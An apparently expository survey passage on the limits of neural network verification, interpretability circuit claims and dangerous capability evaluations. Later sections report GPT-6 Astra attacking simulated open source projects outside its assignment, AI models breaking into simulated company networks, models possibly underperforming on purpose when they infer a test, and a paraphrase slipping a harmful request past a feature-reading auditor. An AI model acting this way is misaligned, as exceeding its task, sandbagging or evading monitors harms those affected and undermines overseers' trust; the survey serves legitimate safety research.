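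Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of standard software. If that output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and tools that returned "safe" lose points. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that returned "safe" lose nothing. Contradictory answers can therefore both score, but only in these borderline cases, which the organisers label separately. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software also rounds, so a very close case might come out differently on another machine.

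### Proofs that a second program can check

According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), a mature verifier is so complex that proving it correct would be nearly infeasible. But a verifier can output each proof for a much simpler program to check, and then only the checker has to be correct.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced such certificates for neural networks. A certificate is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits, such as "this unit is on" and "this unit is off". Each leaf lists multipliers that show a violation would contradict the constraints in that case. Suppose a violation requires y ≥ 2, and the constraints are y ≤ 2x and x ≤ 0.9. Adding the first constraint to twice the second gives y ≤ 1.8, which rules out the violation, so the multipliers are 1 and 2. The checker goes through the tree and redoes these sums. If rounding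 errors made the verifier wrongly report "safe", the check fails at a leaf and the user gets a warning.

Certificates can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Reliable checking also takes time. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker that computes with exact numbers. It offers several modes because more reliable checking usually scales less well.

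Certificates of this kind also work only with particular verifiers. Other verifiers produce different evidence, so one certificate format may not suit them all. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of evidence, including a single bound for the whole input region and a set of smaller regions with a bound for each.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines neural networks in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Verifiers such as CROWN supply certificates, and Lean checks them against the same definition it uses to run the network. The proof does not cover the fast GPU code, and TorchLean explicitly marks where the proof's coverage ends.

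Even a perfect certificate, confirmed by a checker that uses exact numbers, only proves a claim about the network as computed in real arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its calculations, so the claim may not hold for it.

### The wrong network or the wrong property

Developers often train a network in one format and export it to another, ONNX, for verification. George and colleagues point out that some exporters record only the operations of a particular run, so they lose branches that the run did not take. If the exported copy treats the edges of an image differently from the original, a valid proof about the copy may not apply to the original. The ONNX standard does not rule out such differences. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that ONNX's documentation described convolution, a basic operation in image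 networks, in one sentence without a formula.

Errors can also enter when the property is translated into the verifier's input language. In the first version of VNN-LIB, the usual language for such properties, a one-line definition of robustness for a small image became a couple of thousand lines. Users also had to write the negation of what they wanted to prove, and a mistake in the negation makes the verifier prove a different property. Version 2.0, which tools began using at VNN-COMP 2026, has a formal grammar and stricter checks.

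A correctly written property may still be too weak. One property for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks is that they must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy this property and still advise a turn in the wrong direction.

The property may also cover the wrong inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical definition. Specifications therefore cover small regions around known examples. A classifier may be robust around every photograph in its test set and still fail on a new photograph outside those regions.

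### A model in place of the world

When a property concerns what happens after the network acts, the verifier also needs a model of the system's surroundings. Two benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 show how much such a model can leave out.

In one benchmark, the tools had to prove that a controller keeps a drone stable. A small neural network, trained to imitate a quadrotor's motion in two dimensions, stood in for the drone. Two tools settled all 80 instances, but their proofs apply only to the network. To extend them to a real quadrotor, someone would have to bound how much its motion differs from the network's imitation.

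In the other benchmark, an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A second network generates the camera pictures from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and angle and two for everything else in the scene. Nine tools settled all 60 instances. Their proofs cover only pictures the generator can produce, so if it cannot produce pictures with a fuel truck on the taxiway, the proofs do not cover that situation.

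### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs of this kind to advanced AI systems that act in the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. It has three parts:

1. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. It can give probabilities, or ranges where the modellers are unsure.
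2. The safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
3. The verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be an outright proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

When the certificate is an outright proof, the safety argument has three premises. The world model must allow everything that the AI could cause (B ⊆ M). The specification must forbid every real harm (U ⊆ U′, where U is the set of real harms and U′ the set of forbidden effects). The certificate must correctly show that nothing the model allows is forbidden (M ∩ U′ = ∅). If all three hold, the AI causes no harm, but a proof can establish only the third. The first two need evidence from outside mathematics, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone can get that evidence.

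*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that nobody can produce proofs about the physical world that rule out the most serious threats from AI. For example, to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, biologists would need a far more detailed model of the human body than they have. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the current state of the world. A proof about a physical device also stops applying if someone tampers with it, so people would have to keep inspecting the device.

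Proponents reply that the world model need not be complete. Dalrymple and his co-authors write that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the AI will work. A model can also be cautious, using wide ranges for whatever is uncertain. While the AI runs, a monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. Developers also don't have to verify a giant network directly, because an untrusted AI could design a small controller for one task and supply a proof with it. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach for uses such as balancing a power grid.

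These replies are convincing for engineered systems like power grids, where the physics is well understood and operators already have backup procedures. They are weaker for an AI that talks to millions of people. A world model that allowed for every way people might react to an answer would include harmful reactions to almost any answer, so the verifier could prove nothing. A narrower model would make the proof easier but might leave out the reaction that causes harm, and a monitor would help only if it detected the mismatch between the model and reality before the harm occurred.

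By 2026, researchers could carry out all three steps for small control problems. One VNN-COMP benchmark combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a safety rule that must hold in every state within set limits. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving that the rule held in six and finding violations in the other six. These systems have two to six state variables. For a general-purpose chatbot, researchers still lack a usable world model, a formal definition of harm and a verifier that could handle the network.

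## Circuit claims in interpretability

A verifier can bound a network's outputs even if nobody understands how the network works. Interpretability researchers try to explain how it works, partly in the hope of finding dangerous computations that behavioural tests would miss. They often present what they find as a circuit, the part of the network that supposedly produces one behaviour.

### Running part of a network on its own

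Researchers first draw the network as a graph. Each node is a component, such as a neuron, a filter in an image network, or an attention head (a unit that moves information between words) in a language model. A circuit is a selection of these nodes and the connections between them. For example, GPT-2 small can continue "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to" with "Anna", and researchers have traced this ability to a limited set of attention heads.

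Researchers test a circuit by running the model while replacing the activation (the output) of every component outside the circuit. Replacing an activation is called ablation or, especially when the new value comes from another input, patching. Common replacement values are zero, the component's average activation over many inputs, and its activation on a different input.

The value used to replace a component's output can change the conclusion about whether that component matters. Suppose a component outputs 5 for every input, and the next component subtracts 5. Replacing the first component's output with zero shifts every later result by 5 and may ruin the network's answers, so the component looks essential. Replacing it with its average, which is also 5, changes nothing, because the output carries no information about the input.

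### Three claims that need separate tests

Researchers may claim that a circuit matches the model, that every part of it is necessary, and that it leaves out nothing important.

Researchers usually check a circuit's faithfulness, or how closely its behavior matches the model's, by running both on a sample of inputs. Any disagreement they find is real, but there may be others on inputs outside the sample. The test therefore under-approximates the set of disagreements, and a perfect score can overstate how faithful the circuit is.

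Researchers check that every part is necessary by removing one part at a time and seeing whether the match breaks. This test can make an idle part look necessary if the replacement value is badly chosen, as in the example with the constant 5. It can also make a necessary part look idle if that part matters only on inputs outside the sample.

The claim that a circuit leaves out nothing important is the hardest to test, because networks can contain backups. Suppose components A and B compute the same thing, and the network uses whichever value is larger. A circuit containing only A matches the model on every input, and A is necessary to that circuit. But the circuit omits part of the mechanism, because B still produces the behaviour when A is disabled. Ablating A or B alone in the full model has no effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

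*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) cites two earlier studies reporting that language models compensate for ablated components in this way. A small drop in performance after an ablation is therefore only limited evidence that the model does not use the component.

If an audit finds no circuit that makes a model deceive its users, the circuit may not exist, or the method may have missed it. Concluding from this that the model is safe would be the same mistake as concluding that a network is robust because an attack failed.

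### Verifying the circuit and the model together

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample of inputs with a proof that covers a whole region. Their method works as follows:

1. They copy the circuit and place the copy beside the full network.
2. They feed both the same input. In the copy, every component outside the circuit has a fixed value, such as zero.
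3. They treat the pair as one larger network that outputs both sets of scores.
4. They ask the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the two sets of scores never differ by more than a tolerance δ for any input in the region.

Bounding the circuit and the model separately would prove very little, because separate bounds ignore the fact that both receive the same input.

To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing each component in turn. It permanently removes a component only if the verifier can still prove the match. Hadad and colleagues compared this with a version that permanently removes a component whenever the match holds on sampled inputs. They ran both on four image networks, 100 times each. "Robust" in the table means the circuit stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

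| Dataset | Robust, sampled | Robust, verified | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 | 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 180 |

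The 100% figures follow from the design, since the algorithm never removes a component without proof. The low figures for sampling are more informative. On TaxiNet, more than nine in ten circuits that passed the usual test failed somewhere near the inputs used to test them. The sampled circuits were also slightly smaller on every dataset, as one would expect if sampling discards components that matter only on untested inputs.

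When the verifier cannot determine whether removing a component is safe, the component stays in the circuit. Loose bounds therefore make a verified circuit larger than necessary, but not unfaithful. The method also takes longer, by a factor of about 13,000 on CIFAR-10.

Hadad and colleagues also tested whether the circuits depend on the replacement values. They required the match to hold for every combination of values that components outside the circuit could take on inputs from a region. Circuits found with zero ablation passed in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the dataset, and those found with average values passed in 33% to 63%. Verified circuits of similar size always passed, but each took about 90 minutes to find on CIFAR-10.

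All these networks are small image models. For language models, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a method for proving a narrower kind of claim, that an attention mechanism researchers have observed on one input persists under small changes to that input's numerical representation.

### Adding components can break a match

A circuit can miss backups, but including more components isn't always the cautious choice. In reachability analysis, enlarging an enclosure can cause false alarms, but it can't make the enclosure miss a reachable state. Hadad and colleagues show that circuits lack a similar guarantee, using a small example based on exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

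The network has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ output x₁, v₄ and v₅ output x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. The network outputs the XOR of all six, which is always x₂ because the duplicates cancel. Components outside a circuit count as 0.

- The circuit {v₁} outputs x₂, so it matches the network.
- The circuit {v₁, v₂} outputs x₁ XOR x₂, which is wrong whenever x₁ is 1.
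- The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} matches again, because v₂ and v₃ cancel.

The example also shows a flaw in testing components one at a time. Removing v₂ and v₃ together from {v₁, v₂, v₃} leaves {v₁}, which matches. But removing any single component breaks the match, so all three look necessary. An algorithm that removes only one component at a time can therefore stop at the larger circuit.

This cannot happen if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that whenever a circuit passes, every larger circuit that contains it passes too. Removing components one at a time then leads to a circuit from which no group of components can go. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic under the following conditions:

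- The circuit must match the model for every input in a region Z.
- The match must also hold for every set of replacement values that inputs from a region Z′ can produce, where Z′ contains Z.
- The activations that Z′ can produce must mix freely. If some components take their values from one input and the rest take theirs from another, some input in Z′ must produce that combination.

The last condition is hard to meet. The verification section's two-unit network for the absolute value of x violates it, because ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can each equal 1 but never both at once.

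When a test is monotonic, researchers can also calculate a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. Suppose that leaving out components a and b together always breaks the match, and so does leaving out c. Every faithful circuit then contains c and at least one of a and b, so it has at least two components. If an algorithm finds a faithful circuit with two components, no smaller one exists. In some of Hadad and colleagues' runs, the circuit met such a bound exactly. The bound is valid only if leaving out each group breaks the match. If the verifier runs out of time before determining this for a group, that group may not belong in the calculation, and the bound may be too high.

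### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to measure how much an explanation of a network covers. Researchers who understand a network should be able to prove how accurate it is with less work than running it on every input.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all. Their explanation is that a network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one and copies whatever it attends to, so it mostly copies the largest number.

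Ordinary ablation sets the unexplained parts of a network to typical values. A compact proof sets them to the values that would hurt accuracy most, so the accuracy it establishes is a lower bound on the true accuracy. The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
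| Sub-cubic, without the step that keeps shared variables together | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on one minor part | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force. It uses a theorem that the network gives the correct answer for a list of numbers if it does so for certain simpler lists, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values, because the proof checks every such triple. The sub-cubic proofs avoid this by bounding parts of the network separately and adding up the worst cases.

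Adding the worst cases of two parts loses information when both depend on the same variable, as happened with x and x² in interval arithmetic. The step missing from the fourth row of the table reduces this loss by grouping the terms that depend only on the shared variable before taking the minimum. This step doubles the proven accuracy without noticeably more computation.

Small unexplained errors can also compound. Suppose each layer can double any error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own. After ten layers, the worst-case error is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10. The real errors may largely cancel, but a proof can rely on that only if someone has explained why. Gross and colleagues found this problem even in a one-layer network. When they replaced three matrices with simple approximations, the worst-case error in the product of the matrices was orders of magnitude larger than the actual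 error. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, and suggest relaxing worst-case guarantees to heuristic estimates of the typical case.

Compact proofs have since helped to judge between rival explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research teams that gave incompatible but seemingly valid explanations of the same model, which was trained on an algebraic task. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned the earlier explanations and a new one into proofs of the model's accuracy. The new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs, and the paper argues that the earlier ones did not fully explain the model.

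People wrote all these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. A feature is a pattern of activation that ideally corresponds to one concept. The method works in principle for any model with a crosscoder, but the bounds are informative only within single layers, and the errors are still too large to prove anything useful about a whole language model.

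Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron. The proof assumes that one feature dominates each neuron, but in standard crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to avoid overlap raised this share to 80% but also increased its reconstruction error by 20%. This training makes shorter proofs more plausible, but nobody has yet used it to certify a full model.

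### Many circuits that pass the same tests

Too many explanations can also pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. For each of these 85, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total, and most were incompatible with one another.

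They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' internal steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the count left out the largest circuits. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not remove the problem. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve it either, because several were often equally simple.

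These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, but *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found a similar ambiguity in a language model. On one task, three variants of an automatic circuit-finding method produced circuits with the same error rate but sizes of 23, 17 and 10. Their overlaps with a typical circuit for the task, measured as shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit, were 42%, 10% and 9%.

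Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. That is reasonable when prediction is the only goal, but less reassuring for someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour, since disabling one circuit may leave another that also produces it.

### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. For example, a natural algorithm for two-digit addition has a variable that records whether to carry a one. A researcher runs the network on 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and on 18 + 11, which doesn't, then copies the suspected carry variable from the second run into the first. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should fall from 91 to 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches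 the algorithm's.

The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually train an alignment map, a reversible function that describes the activations in new coordinates. They then swap one or more of these coordinates. Most use linear maps, often rotations, but the theory doesn't require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, the test is useless. With an arbitrarily flexible map, any network implements any algorithm for its task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

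- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer retains enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can decode both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and output an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

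In experiments, the last assumption turned out to be unnecessary. Language models with random weights can't tell who received the bag in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, but with flexible maps they still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that solves this task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on a fully trained model, so restricting the map made the test more informative.

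In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They allow that a network implements an algorithm under any such map, because the map lets a researcher control the network. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict behaviour on new inputs. If a network has a general method for checking whether a price lies between two numbers, the method should still work when the price is in Turkish lira. They cite work in which linear maps helped predict how models would handle such variations. Sutter and colleagues also point out that their theorem does not guarantee that a map will work on unseen inputs.

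But requiring linear maps is not enough. *Parasite Features* shows that they too can connect unrelated parts of a network. Suppose a model stores two numbers about a sentence. The first is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". The second determines the verb, which is "is" if the number is negative and "are" if it is positive. The second number is −1 for both "the man" and "the woman" because both are singular, so gender doesn't affect the verb.

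Suppose a researcher swaps the sum of the two numbers between sentences and leaves their difference alone. The pair for "man" is (−3, −1), with a sum of −4 and a difference of −2. The pair for "woman" is (3, −1), with a sum of 2. Giving the "man" sentence the sum from the "woman" sentence produces (0, 2), and the model switches from "is" to "are". The researcher might conclude that gender controls the verb, although the swap itself created the connection.

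Sutter and colleagues found such a false connection in the language model Pythia-1B. They also found a more plausible one in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Rotations had not revealed a carry variable in this model, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to reveal one. When the team removed the two dimensions the map had identified, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. Those dimensions were apparently unnecessary for addition, though the model may have compensated for their loss.

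### What sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs leave out

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a layer's activations using a few active features. A transcoder also uses a few active features, but it predicts a layer's output from its input. Both methods leave some error. For example, if the true activation is 10 and the features account for 7, the other 3 is unexplained.

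In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the model's answer to a particular prompt. The graphs include error terms for whatever the features miss. Adding these terms makes the reconstruction match the model exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features explain the answer. The error terms have no human-readable meaning and could hide a dangerous computation. They also apply only to that prompt.

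The unexplained part can be large. *Interactions between crosscoder features* measured how well a small language model performed when reconstructed activations replaced the real ones. On a scale where 1 means no loss of performance and 0 means performance as bad as if the layer's contribution were deleted, the score averaged above 0.9 for the first layer but only 0.13 for the last.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded the largest gap between such a replacement and the real activations over a set of paraphrases, using an attack for the lower bound and a verifier for the upper bound. For GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers. The rising lower bound shows that the replacements became less faithful, whereas a rising upper bound alone might only mean that the verifier's estimate had become looser. The bounds apply to each layer separately because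 the verifier cannot yet track the paraphrases through the whole model.

The features also changed when the wording did. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase, and measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of features in either list. The table shows the results for sparse autoencoders in the worst-affected layer.

| Model | Overlap after replacing one word with a synonym | Overlap after rewriting the sentence |
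|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 27% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 55% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 37% | 12% |

An overlap of 5% means that only about two of the 20 features stayed on the list. Paraphrases the researchers didn't try could lower the overlap further. But GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful explanation should reflect such changes, so a changed list is not always an error in the replacement network.

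In one example, an auditor reads a model's features to decide whether to block a request. The original wording activates features about growing a pathogen, so the auditor blocks it. A paraphrase activates features about workplace culture instead, so the auditor lets it through.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 on whole sets of activations. This cut the proved upper bound on the gap by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would survive every paraphrase in the set.

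## Dangerous capability evaluations

Developers and governments test what large language models can do because nobody can yet prove what a model will never do, and researchers who look for dangerous computations inside it may miss them. Testers give the model dangerous tasks, or harmless stand-ins such as breaking into a simulated company network, and count how many it completes. The results help developers decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to add.

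### Capability as a best score

A model may fail a hacking task when it gets one attempt and no tools, but complete it when it can run code and try fifty times. Researchers use "elicitation" for anything that brings out what a model can do, including better prompts, tools, extra computation and further training.

Let E be the set of elicitation methods available to the people who might misuse a model, and let s(e) be the model's score on some dangerous tasks under method e. Its capability is the best score that any of these people could get:

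C = max s(e) over all e in E

Testers can try only some of the methods in E, so their best score is at most C. The difference is the elicitation gap. A valid success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure proves only that it failed under the methods the testers tried. A model that infers it is being tested may also do badly on purpose, which would make its score too low.

The result of an evaluation depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a task once in 20 attempts on average, a test with one attempt will usually record a failure, but an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. This helps the attacker only if they can recognise the attempt that worked, which is easy for a break-in and harder for a chemical recipe.

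*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, states that the OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 short hacking tasks at least once. On another set of tests, the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges, though a group with more time or better tools might still use it to solve some of them.

### Propensity, uplift and risk

A model's propensity is what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated open source projects outside its assignment. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, this happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not address internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. The model had the same abilities in both sets of runs, but its propensity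 to attack fell from 12% to 0.4%.

Refusals can make a capable model look incapable. If a model declines to answer questions about weapons, its score on a weapons test shows how well its safeguards work but gives little information about what it knows. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies test each model with and without safeguards, and found that they rarely did both. Google had reported dangerous capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, although customers could trivially remove the safeguards from two versions by fine-tuning them on any data they liked. Meta had tested models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests.

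Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than without it. In a trial Anthropic reported in 2025, people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. A model can know a lot but give little uplift, for example if the same facts are easy to find in a library.

Risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, what else they would need, and who might stop them. An evaluation doesn't measure these factors, so the risk would remain uncertain even if C were known exactly.

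### How much better elicitation raises scores

Boyi Wei and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can improve an AI hacking agent with little computation. They used eight hours on one high-end GPU, with no outside help, to raise the agent's score on a set of beginners' hacking tasks by more than 40% relative to its starting score.

Sometimes a larger token budget is enough to improve a model's results. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute reported tests in which models attacked simulated networks using different token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs no skill to raise the budget. If testers stop at 10 million tokens because of cost, they measure only what the model can do for an attacker with the same budget.

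The 40% and 59% figures depend on the starting agent, since a badly designed one leaves more room for improvement. They are also lower bounds on the elicitation gap, because someone may find a method that works better. A developer therefore can't add either figure to a measured score and treat the result as an upper bound.

### When a score overstates the danger

Other errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) describes a test of whether a model can discover security flaws, in which the model must exploit a flaw in some code to obtain a hidden piece of text. If the task was in its training data, the model may reproduce a solution from memory, and the testers will credit it with research it did not do. It might also find a description of the flaw online. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but real attackers have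 that access, so the test may then understate what the model can do for them.

The task may also be easier than the real threat. Many hacking tests come from capture-the-flag contests, in which people solve security puzzles to find hidden text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's tests, Ghanem (2025) explained that these puzzles are less realistic and complex than actual attacks and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders do. A model that solves them may still be unable to break into a bank.

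Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured a similar gap for ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models to score well on them, and many benchmarks compare new models with old ones instead of with people. The researchers instead gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's.

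*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results. None of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two roughly tie on the index, but Fable averaged 82% on the work tasks and Astra averaged 65%.

The models did solve the benchmark problems, but it is an error to conclude that they can do the job. The scores on Epoch's tasks are also lower bounds, because a model might do better if a person corrected its first draft. The gap may also differ in size for dangerous tasks, because a hacker may need only one clumsy attack to succeed, while an employer wants consistently good work.

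### A break-in with no defenders

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports the clearest recent success. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Earlier networks contained a weakness for models to find, but the institute's staff planted none in this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

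| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

One success would have proved that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into this network without human help. Its twelve successes in twelve runs are also evidence that it can do so reliably. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. So, with 95% confidence and assuming the runs were independent, its success rate on this test is above 78%.

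The model had three advantages, however, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026): the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model extra access. The result therefore does not prove that the model could have broken in without the extra access or escaped the notice of a security team. It also does not show that a member of the public could use the released version this way. These claims may still be true, but testing them would take runs without these advantages.

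In other ways the test may understate the danger, because a criminal could work alongside the model and might give it a larger budget or better tools. The result proves what happened in the simulation, but it could overstate or understate the threat to a real company.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures prove much less than the other models' successes. All three models faced the same network, so the failures are evidence that Sol is weaker, but it might have succeeded with better elicitation. The institute had been similarly careful in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to take over one of its easier networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes the institute's conclusion that the model can exploit systems with a "weak security posture". The conclusion does not extend to stronger systems, which the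 test had not covered.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester sends a model n harmful requests and it refuses them all. If its true rate of harmful answers is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

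AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a test with no failures gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/520, or 0.58%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 0.57%, or one in 174. Even a few failures raise the bound, and the 2 failures in 500 from the tests of GPT-6 Astra put it at about 1.3%.

Whether 0.58% is low enough depends on how many people use the model. At 100 million such requests a day, a rate just under the bound would produce more than half a million harmful answers.

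### Kaur's evidential ceiling

The 3/n rule gives a bound but does not show how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur calculates this by comparing two hypotheses. Under the risky one, the model gives harmful answers at rate p, and under the safer one, at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the risky hypothesis divided by its chance under the safer one:

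Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The new odds of the risky hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by Λ. In the table, someone first considers the two hypotheses equally likely and then sees 520 clean answers. The last column shows how many clean answers would shift the odds by a factor of ten.

| Risky rate | Safer rate | Odds shift towards safety by a factor of | Probability of the risky rate falls from 50% to | Clean answers needed for a factor of ten |
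|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.03 | 49.3% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 1.003 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

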